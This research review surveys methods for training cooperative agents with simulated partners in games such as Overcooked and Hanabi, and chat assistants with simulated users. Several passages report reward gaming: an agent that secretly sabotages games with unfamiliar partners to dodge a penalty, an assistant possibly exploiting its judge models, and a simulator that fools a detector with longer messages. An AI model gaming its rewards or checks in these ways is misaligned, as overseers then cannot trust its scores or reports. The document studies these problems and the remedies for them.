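S(D) = E over test players π of [ max over π* in D of J(π*, π) ].

This measures coverage in points. A new partner adds coverage only if it suits players whom the existing partners suit badly. To find such partners, one can measure cross-play, the score two separately trained agents earn when they play together. High cross-play means their conventions are compatible and one of the agents is redundant.

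A method called LIPO turns this into a training objective. In the form that Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) give in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, each partner π_j maximises

J(π_j, π_j) − λ · max over k ≠ j of J(π_j, π_k),

its score with itself minus a penalty for its score with the most compatible other partner.

An agent can lower its cross-play score, and so its penalty, by finding a new way to cook, but it is easier to cook in the usual way and sabotage the game whenever its partner is a stranger. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that identifies strangers by first putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the cook will pick the plate up, and the two then work normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook sabotages the game. Its scores make this agent look incompatible with all the others, but it has added no new convention.

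Their remedy, CoMeDi, adds games of "mixed play". Up to a random moment, the moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. Then, without any signal, the game becomes ordinary self-play, and the agent earns points for cooperating from whatever position it is in. An untouched plate no longer shows reliably that cooperation will be penalised, so sabotage stops paying. The objective becomes

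J(π_j, π_j) + λ_M · J_mixed(π_j) − λ_X · max over k of J(π_j, π_k),

and CoMeDi trains partners one at a time, comparing each with those already finished.

Loo and colleagues measured sabotage in a toy task where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks and either can end the game by leaving the area. Averaged over eight agents, the rate of leaving early in cross-play games was 59% for LIPO and 9% for CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues' own method, which simulates cooperative continuations from many more positions reached with unfamiliar partners, reduced it to 1%.

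Even without sabotage, a penalty on compatibility can select the wrong population. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which a robust agent needs practice with partners heading for each of four corners. LIPO's objective gives this set of partners a score of 36 − 48α, where α is the weight of the penalty. It gives 40 − 40α to a set that covers only two of the corners, each twice. The second set scores higher for every positive α, so tuning the penalty cannot fix the problem.

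The benefit of these refinements to human partners is less clear. In Sarkar and colleagues' user study, an agent trained with CoMeDi's partners clearly beat self-play and a method based on differences in actions, and it scored higher than human pairs. But when Loo and colleagues had 40 people play the kitchen game with agents trained on partners from LIPO, CoMeDi and their own method, all three agents scored about the same, including the one trained with the method most prone to sabotage in the toy task.

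Despite those similar averages, each agent's results varied with how people played. The agent trained with CoMeDi's partners delivered 1.72 more dishes than its average with people who often put soup in dishes, and 1.87 fewer with people who seldom did. For Loo and colleagues' agent, the differences were only +0.74 and −0.43, but its results varied more with how often people picked up onions (+1.30 and −1.33). Some of this variation is to be expected, because a person who rarely dishes up soup has probably been in a game that was going badly. But the results suggest that each agent worked better with some kinds of player than with others.

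### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

All these methods keep the kitchen fixed and vary the partner. Jha and colleagues did the reverse. In their Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), a single agent trains by self-play, but in a different kitchen each time:

maximise over π: E over kitchens m of [ J(π, π; m) ].

The paper illustrates the idea with a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must reach different green squares. A self-play agent settles on a fixed rule, such as "red goes up, blue goes down", and fails with a partner that has learned the opposite. An FCP agent can learn to go wherever its partner doesn't, but it fails if the squares move. When the starting positions and goals change in every game, a rule tied to particular squares is useless, so the agent has to learn something more general. The CEC agent earned 0.931 with unfamiliar partners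 in a layout it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens, and they kept the five standard ones out of training. They compared CEC with FCP and with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. The FCP and E3T agents, each trained in one kitchen, earned no points in 100 newly generated kitchens, so training with varied partners had not prepared them for new kitchens.

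Eighty people then played in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. FCP and E3T had trained in these kitchens, but CEC had not. Even so, CEC scored higher than FCP, though lower than E3T. People still gave CEC the best ratings overall, including for adapting to them and being the least frustrating partner. It also collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the way is a general habit that helps in almost any kitchen. This habit may also lower scores, because an agent that follows its partner's lead will go along with a poor plan.

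An agent can become a better partner for strangers without practising with any, if its training is varied in other ways, as Carroll and colleagues had thought possible in 2019. But varied environments don't remove the need for varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that separately trained CEC agents still form different conventions. In one corner of Coordination Ring, for example, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

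Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both. It trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late checkpoints of each, as FCP does. It then trains a new agent with these frozen partners, again across many kitchens:

maximise over π: E over kitchens m and partners π_p of [ J(π, π_p; m) ].

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety with a standard network, without good results. CECP also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, and to do this well the agent has to anticipate its partner's move. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's scores with unfamiliar agents. In a simple foraging game with new partners and new goal positions, CEC earned about half as much as CECP.

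Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with CECP and five other methods, including FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and CEC. CECP scored significantly higher than all five, even though it had never trained in either kitchen, unlike the methods trained in a single kitchen. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The agent's success seems to come partly from judging how good its partner is. From the agent's internal state, a simple classifier could tell whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. This suggests that some of what the agent learned from variation in skill, the most useful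 ingredient in FCP, carried over to people. The agent also adapted its play to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was expert, but used the onion to complete another pot if its partner was weak, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

Variety among training partners poorly predicted how well an agent worked with people. Zhang and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners' actions in the standard kitchens. It averaged 0.43 for CoMeDi's population, 0.34 for MEP's, 0.31 for FCP's and 0.30 for CECP's, so the best agent, CECP, had trained with the least varied partners by this measure. A developer who chose a synthetic population by this score would have picked CoMeDi's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety, though, because CECP also had varied kitchens and the prediction task.

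This trial compared CECP only with methods that had not been trained on human play. It therefore shows that CECP makes better use of simulated experience than earlier methods do, but it doesn't show whether human data would have helped.

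## When do simulated partners fall short of human play data?

CECP's trial did not show whether human play data would have improved on simulated partners. Liang and colleagues tested this with GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation). GAMMA can learn from simulated play, human play or both, so they could change the data source while keeping the rest of the training much the same.

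### A model that generates partners

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) gives a new agent a fixed list of partners. GAMMA replaces the list with a continuous range of partners, which it learns from recorded games using a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses data into a few numbers while the other reconstructs the data from them:

- The encoder reads a recorded game τ and estimates the player's hidden style z, a list of 16 numbers. Nobody labels the styles. The numbers come to stand for whatever helps to predict a player's moves, such as skill or a preferred route.
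- The decoder takes z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action.

Training maximises

E[ Σ_t log p(a_t | z, game so far) ] − β · KL( q(z|τ) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions. In the second, KL measures how far the encoder's estimate q(z|τ) is from a standard bell curve, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the styles close to the bell curve, so a z drawn at random from it should yield a plausible partner, perhaps one who combines habits from several recorded players. A new agent then practises with a new partner, drawn this way, in every game.

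A small human sample can shift this range. Liang and colleagues run the encoder on the human games, average the resulting styles to get z̄, and draw partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). If z were a single number and the human average were 2, the share of practice partners with z above 1 would rise from 16% to 84%. The researchers also retrain the decoder on the human games. Most of the data still comes from simulated play, but the human games determine which partners the agent meets most often.

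### Results in an easier and a harder kitchen

Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games of Overcooked with the resulting agents in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, cooks can carry ingredients around a central counter or pass them across it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, so cooks can make onion or tomato soup. Each cook has to work out what the other is making, because a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The human training data consisted of 20 to 50 recorded games.

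| Practice partners | Human games used | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, learned from MEP's population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human play | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, learned from human play | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA, learned from MEP's population and shifted towards human play | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

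In the harder kitchen, the agent trained with a clone of human play beat the agents trained directly with the three simulated populations. Strouse and colleagues found the opposite in simpler kitchens, though FCP's population here had only 24 partners, a quarter of the number they used. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with MEP's population still clearly beat the one trained with the clone.

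The agent that combined both kinds of data scored highest in each kitchen. Liang and colleagues report that it beat the best baselines by 60% and 43%, but based on the scores they report, its lead was about 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone in the harder kitchen. The 9% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.426).

Comparing the combined agent with the one that used GAMMA on MEP's population alone better shows what the human games added. The difference was 12% in Counter Circuit and 5% in the harder kitchen, where it was only slightly larger than its standard error. The combined agent beat MEP by 29 points in the harder kitchen, and 24 of those points came from using the simulated population more effectively.

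None of the agents in CoMeDi's population learned to make tomato soup, and GAMMA couldn't fix this. According to Liang and colleagues, an onion cook and a tomato cook can together leave the kitchen in a state from which neither can recover. CoMeDi requires its agents to cooperate from whatever position they reach, so it tends not to include both kinds of cook. GAMMA can blend the styles in its data, but it had no tomato cook to learn from, so it raised the score only from 27.1 to 34.7. Even a small sample of human games would have revealed the gap if at least one player had made tomato soup.

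### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

The clone's advantage in the harder kitchen did not last. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) froze GAMMA's model of MEP's population and trained a second network, the "adversary", to choose styles z with which the new agent does badly. They call this method GOAT.

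An adversary that simply minimises the team's score finds useless partners. In the researchers' test it mostly returned to one small region of styles, including a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary instead maximises regret, the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the learning agent:

Regret = J(π_P, π_P) − J(π_P, π_C).

A partner that scores 0 with its own copy produces no regret. One that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent produces a regret of 60. That partner is worth practising with because better play is possible. The frozen model has learned only from cooperative play, which is meant to prevent the adversary from creating saboteurs.

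Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents in the same two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did about as well as GAMMA. In the harder kitchen, it scored significantly higher than the others and beat the previous best method by 38%, although one rival had trained with cloned human play. A better search through simulated partners can therefore make up for a lack of human data, even in a complex kitchen. But the trial left out the version of GAMMA that used human games, so it doesn't show whether such games would have improved GOAT too. The search can also only find partners that the frozen model can generate, so it could not have found a tomato cook in CoMeDi's population.

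### Unfamiliar positions and hidden information

Simulated variety may work well in Overcooked because of what the game demands. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) investigated why agents trained separately fail when they play together. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, and ten more by self-play in which games began from positions that pairs of the agents had reached together. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself, so it had no chance to learn another agent's conventions.

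| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with a copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two standard kitchens, agents worked about as well with strangers as with copies even after ordinary training. Most of the failures therefore came from positions the agents had never seen, not from incompatible conventions. This may be why untrained partners, erratic partners and randomly generated kitchens all help in Overcooked. Each puts an agent in unfamiliar positions, whether or not it resembles human play.

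Overcooked players also see the whole kitchen, so neither has to infer what the other knows. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and, in some cases, only one can see which recipe to make. Varied starting positions helped much less in these kitchens. In one, where a cook can reveal the recipe only by starting to make it, varied starts raised the average score with strangers from 36 to 112. In another, where the cooks have to work out a code during the game, they raised it only from −81 to −55 (wrong deliveries lose points).

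FCP's average scores with unfamiliar partners ranged from 1 to 46 across six such kitchens, far below the 145 or more that self-play agents scored with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues tested only pairs of AI agents and used a fairly small FCP population. Still, their results make it risky to generalise from success in ordinary Overcooked to tasks where partners have different information.

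### Hanabi and Off-Belief Learning

The card game Hanabi depends almost entirely on interpreting a partner. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, from 1 up to 5. They see one another's cards but not their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Each card played correctly earns a point, up to 25. The third failed play ends the game.

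A player who is told only that a card is red can't know whether it fits on the red stack now. Players can agree that the hint means "play this card", or they can agree on another meaning. Self-play agents often develop codes that only their own copies understand.

Off-Belief Learning avoids this without using human data. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) explains that a level-1 agent learns to interpret past moves as if a random player had made them. It can use the fact that a card is red, but it infers almost nothing from the partner's decision to mention it. A level-2 agent interprets moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on. Training runs that start from the same literal reading tend to arrive at compatible conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) reports tests in which level-4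 agents scored 24.2 with their own copies and 23.9 with agents from other training runs.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared this approach with training on human games. They collected 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players share a published set of conventions. They used all of them to build human proxies for the tests, but released only 1,858 for other researchers to train on. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games with the two-player proxies. A game scores zero if the players lose all three lives.

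| Agent | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a clone of human play | Full collection | 22.59 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Trained with a clone of human play | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| The clone itself | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning beat the agent that used the small human dataset, but scored 1.55 points below the one that used the full collection. FCP did much worse than either, even though its population contained 144 partners. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one final FCP agent, so another run might have done somewhat better or worse.

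The number of human games also affects how good a partner researchers can build from them. A clone that copies people's usual moves can fail when the game takes an unusual turn. The small-data clone scored only 2.12 on its own, yet an agent that practised with it scored 19.41. In Overcooked, FCP beat an agent trained with a clone of only a few games, so a better clone might have reversed the result.

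### Conventions that people happen to share

Arbitrary conventions are a harder problem for simulation than unfamiliar positions. Suppose a community has settled ten questions about what hints mean, each with two equally good answers. An agent that picks its answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the community on all ten. A population of 36 such agents, the number of separate training runs in the Hanabi version of FCP, would include an agent that matches on all ten about 3.5% of the time. An agent could try to learn its partner's conventions during the game, but in Hanabi the third failed play ends the game.

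Fukushima and his co-authors devised a measure of how much players rely on such meanings, called the convention gap. For every card played, they calculate the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people on hanab.live and −0.6 for pairs of rule-based AI agents.

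When people played with AI partners, the gap for the people's own moves was 16.4 points. They took similar risks with all three AI agents, playing cards with a literal failure probability of 38–41%. Only 14.4% of those plays failed with an agent that accounted for how a person would act on its hints, compared with 34.4% with an agent that didn't. People seem to read intentions into hints whether or not the hints carry any.

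Simulated training can reproduce some human conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared the human games from hanab.live with games played by agents trained at five levels of Off-Belief Learning. When players acted on a colour hint immediately, the convention gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level-5 agents. Both treated the hint as a signal to play the card, although the agents had never seen a human game. Some human conventions are apparently not arbitrary, because the game itself favours them.

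The main exception was the finesse, a convention that hanab.live players teach one another. A player hints at one card to get the partner to play a different card, whose position in the hand they have agreed on in advance. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level-5 plays, and the agents gained far less from them. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that Off-Belief Learning may be unable to express such a hint, because it starts from a player whose hints concern only the cards they touch.

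Teams also score lower when one agent reads meanings that its partner didn't intend. Level-1 agents averaged 21.09 points with their own copies but 19.33 with a level-5 partner. After a colour hint from a level-1 partner, the level-5 agent's plays failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% when its partner was also level 5.

### How far human proxies can be trusted

All the scores in the Hanabi challenge come from games with proxies, not people. Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies by cloning human play and then improving them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone. If λ is the weight of the penalty, training minimises

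(1 − λ) · (loss from playing badly) + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy).

The two-player clones, which lacked the extra training, scored zero in 11–18% of games with their own copies, compared with 0.1% or fewer for the proxies, which had it. On human games held back from training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. The person's move was among the proxies' top four 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did.

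Such averages can miss rare but important habits. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions people share with Off-Belief agents but lost the ones specific to people. If the challenge's proxies have the same fault, Off-Belief Learning's score of 21.04 may overstate how well it would play with hanab.live regulars, since the proxies would seldom expose its weakness with the finesse. The score of 22.59 may also be an overstatement, because that agent practised with a clone built from the same collection of games as the proxies.

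Liang and colleagues saw a similar problem in Overcooked. In Counter Circuit, their combined agent ended up no better than the agent trained with a human clone when each played with a proxy, but it scored 91.1 to the other agent's 53.5 when they played with people. They had warned that an agent trained with one clone can exploit a similar clone without getting better at working with people, so they relied on the human trial to compare such agents.

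Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between people and the proxies to future work. Until someone runs them, the challenge measures only how well agents play with imitations of one community. Casual players who have never learned that community's conventions may need a different partner.

### What AI-only tests say about human preferences

Siu and colleagues had 241 people play Hanabi, four games with each of two agents, and rate each agent's teamwork. People gave Off-Belief agents some of the highest ratings. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best scores with unrelated AI partners (16.4 and 16.1, compared with 13.5 for level-4 Off-Belief Learning), but people rated them poorly. Any-Play's training resembles FCP's, so flaws in the Hanabi proxies may not fully explain FCP's low score with them.

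Agents' scores in AI-only games weakly predicted people's ratings. The correlations below exclude an agent that played at random. Including it would raise the first correlation, for example, from 0.168 to 0.447.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the agent's own copy | 0.168 |
| Score with agents from other runs of the same method | 0.234 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.047 (not significant) |
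| Score with people | 0.203 |

People rate the same agent differently, and no single score for the agent can predict those differences, so high correlations were never likely. The study also included only eight agents. But even an agent's score with people predicted their ratings only weakly, so part of the problem is that people want more from a partner than points. They reacted badly to moves that looked irrational. Participants could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and 43% of the presses after an agent played a card were for a card the agent should have known would fail.

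AI-only tests can also overstate how well agents will score with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents trained with varied, deliberately imperfect simulated partners. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between AI agents, which the paper attributes to differences in the players' experience.

### Partners with human limits

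Researchers can also base simulated partners on what is known about people, without recordings of their play. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) built human physical limits into the partners. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters.

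Each simulated partner sees the game 80–110 milliseconds late on average, needs another 60–80 to press a key, and pauses for 120–150 before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and angle. The researchers took these ranges from published studies of human perception and movement, and gave each of 45 partners its own values. Each partner then learned to play as well as it could within its limits.

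In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and the researchers compared their play with the agents' on 22 features, such as how long they held each key. They measured the difference between two groups by energy distance, which is

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are random members of one group and Y and Y′ of the other. Subtracting the last two terms keeps a group from seeming distant only because its members vary. The constrained agents were 4.12 from the human players and the unconstrained ones 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average.

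The physical limits made the simulated partners more human-like but did not reproduce the differences between people. The average time a player held down the main-engine key had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds among people but only 49 among the constrained agents. An agent also can't learn a community's conventions from physical limits, so this approach suits games of timing better than games like Hanabi.

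Simmons and colleagues then trained new agents with the constrained partners. The new agents did about as well as FCP when paired with simulated partners from methods that neither had trained with. AI-only scores predicted human ratings poorly in Hanabi, so this result is weak evidence of how the new agents would work with people. The researchers plan to test whether the AI-only ranking holds by having 100 people play with the new agents and competing ones.

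## Do assistants trained on simulated users serve real users better?

The users a chat assistant practises with determine which conversations it learns to handle, just as an agent's practice partners in a cooperative game determine which positions it learns to handle. Suh and colleagues argue that a language model playing a user responds so predictably that the assistant practises on a narrow set of conversations, while real people can respond to the same reply in many different ways.

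Chat also has no automatic score like the one in Overcooked. In their experiment, other language models scored the assistant, so the assistant could get high rewards by exploiting the habits of the simulated user, the scoring models or both.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user a goal, such as rewriting a text more concisely. A language model had summarised these goals from real conversations. The assistant couldn't see the goal and had to work it out over at most five exchanges. Two judge models that could see the goal then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. Training raised that score, and each training run used around 100,000 simulated conversations.

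All four simulated users were versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. The simplest was a role-player, prompted to act as a human who makes vague requests, puts in little effort and occasionally makes mistakes. The second had the same prompt but opened with a real person's message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The third also drew from a few hand-written personas. One was in a hurry and complained about long answers, another typed carelessly, and another asked about things the assistant couldn't know.

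For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the users' side of 268,636 WildChat conversations. This is behavioural cloning, the method Carroll and colleagues used to build partners for Overcooked. The fine-tuned user also started from real opening messages.

The researchers compared the resulting assistants in two ways. The first used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out of WildChat. Each assistant wrote the next reply in a conversation, three models that had not served as judges in training checked the replies against a list of about 11 requirements, and the assistant that met more of them won. The second was a study in which 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants, chose one and continued from it.

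| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Win rate against it with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-player with real opening messages and personas | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Participants showed no measurable preference for the assistant trained with the plain role-player over the untrained one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to both, choosing it over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. They often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long.

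In the study with people, the plain role-player wrote its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned user started from real ones, so some of the advantage may come from the real openings. On WildBench, an assistant trained with real openings and role-played replies beat the plain role-player's assistant 55.2% of the time. But the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat that one 60.0% of the time, so the later messages mattered too.

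Adding personas made little difference. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, which differs from an even split by well under the 2.8-point margin of error. It lost to the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user 58.5% of the time. A larger or better set of personas might do more.

The benefit also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing and 10.2 more in editing than the assistant trained with the plain role-player, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The participants were all writing, so the study probably shows the effect where it is largest.

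### Overfitting to a simulated user

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulated user, including a second fine-tuned one that was trained on later WildChat conversations and was not used to train the assistants. The table gives the judges' average scores, rescaled to 100.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | With real openings | With openings and personas | With fine-tuned user |
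|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because judges give higher ratings to conversations with cooperative users. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored within 0.2 points of the best when tested with that role-player, but 9.6 and 9.8 points below the best when tested with the two fine-tuned users. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest in every row, including those for role-players it had not trained with.

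The gap widened as conversations went on. With the fine-tuned user, later messages were harder to handle, and scores fell faster for an assistant trained with role-played replies. With the role-playing test user, scores stayed roughly level across turns.

Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user therefore helped to rank the assistants, but it still overstated their improvement. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12 points above the untrained one with each of the fine-tuned simulated users, yet real people were equally likely to choose either assistant. The same models supplied the training reward and judged these tests, so the assistant may have learned to write responses that those models score highly.

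*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the assistant's training reward from the simulated user itself. Assistants trained this way met more WildBench requirements than those trained with a separate judge, and training them took much less computation. But when one model both simulates the user and judges the assistant, its mistakes can affect both roles.

### What the real conversations contributed

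Using a more capable model to role-play users with personas did not produce a better assistant. The trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 61.3% with the original 14-billion-parameter model, 60.0% with a newer model of the same size and 63.3% with a newer 32-billion-parameter model, and none of these differences was significant. When models fine-tuned on real messages simulated the users, the win rate rose from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Larger fine-tuned models also predicted real users' words more accurately, which may explain the improvement.

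Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It read real WildChat conversations up to a certain point and wrote the next reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning 57–63% of comparisons, and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user (49.3%).

WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Training on whole conversations seems to have helped, but the human data alone could provide most of the benefit. The fine-tuned user is best understood as a way to make better use of 268,636 human conversations.

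These conversations also go out of date. The fine-tuned simulated user learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a new assistant changes during training and can produce conversations unlike any those people had. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from the middle of real conversations and running them for only a few turns, or collecting new human conversations from time to time. All their data was in English, and their assistants were very small by current standards.

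In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to train a simulated user on generated messages before they switched to real data. When models were asked to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, they agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. Real commenters also mocked the post, responded emotionally or analysed how Reddit works.

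When Wu and Khatua trained a simulator on 10,000 generated replies, its reward rose steadily, but when they used about 10,000 real replies, the reward hardly changed. The reward measured similarity to a single reply, so even a perfect simulator would score poorly on a post that people answer in many different ways. The comparison still shows that a rising reward on generated data is little evidence of how well a simulator imitates people.

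### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 models do the same. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake. People were briefer and vaguer, and more likely to object or blame the agent. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

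*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a similar difference in complaints about failed services. Real customers were blunt, emotional and often confrontational, while simulated ones hedged and stayed polite.

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four of the index's six parts concern behaviour. If M is the simulated figure for some habit and H is the human one, the score for that habit is

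100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

This compares one number for each population, usually an average, so the index wouldn't show whether a few furious customers were missing.

Fine-tuning on real messages did not help on this test. UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on WildChat much as Suh and colleagues' simulated user was, scored only 62.0. People in open-ended chats don't behave like customers changing an order, so the human data may have to come from the setting where the assistant will work.

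Fine-tuned simulated users also tend to lose track of their task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) count a simulated conversation as valid if it ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, conveys at least 80% of what the user wants, and passes as human with at least one of three automatic detectors. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more capable model than those in Suh and colleagues' study, followed its instructions well but passed as human only 10.2% of the time.

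Gul and colleagues reached 46.2% with a new simulator, UserLM-2.0. They started from a model fine-tuned on WildChat, then rewarded it both for covering the task and for fooling a detector. With a fixed detector, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

A simulated user can be useful for training without being valid in this sense. Suh and colleagues' simulated user failed the standard about six times out of seven, but people still preferred the assistant trained with it. Real opening messages had already stated part of each task, which may have helped. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRRORBENCH* that simulated users whose messages seemed realistic to judges could still differ from people in how varied their vocabulary was.

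Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users match how often people decide to rely on an AI's answer instead of looking it up. Even the closest model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

### Dialect, age and country

An average over all users can also hide which users a simulation represents badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do shopping tasks from τ-bench with the same agent, GPT-4o.

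The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, with nothing else changed. Seshadri and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4.5's training data may have included the benchmark. Still, a nine-point difference could change which of two agents looks better if they were tested with different simulated customers.

For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with a simulated customer and chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. The average with simulated customers was therefore 50%. They measured the mismatch with people as a calibration error,

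Σ_i w_i · | s_i(people) − s_i(simulated) |,

where s_i is the success rate at difficulty level i and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
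| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

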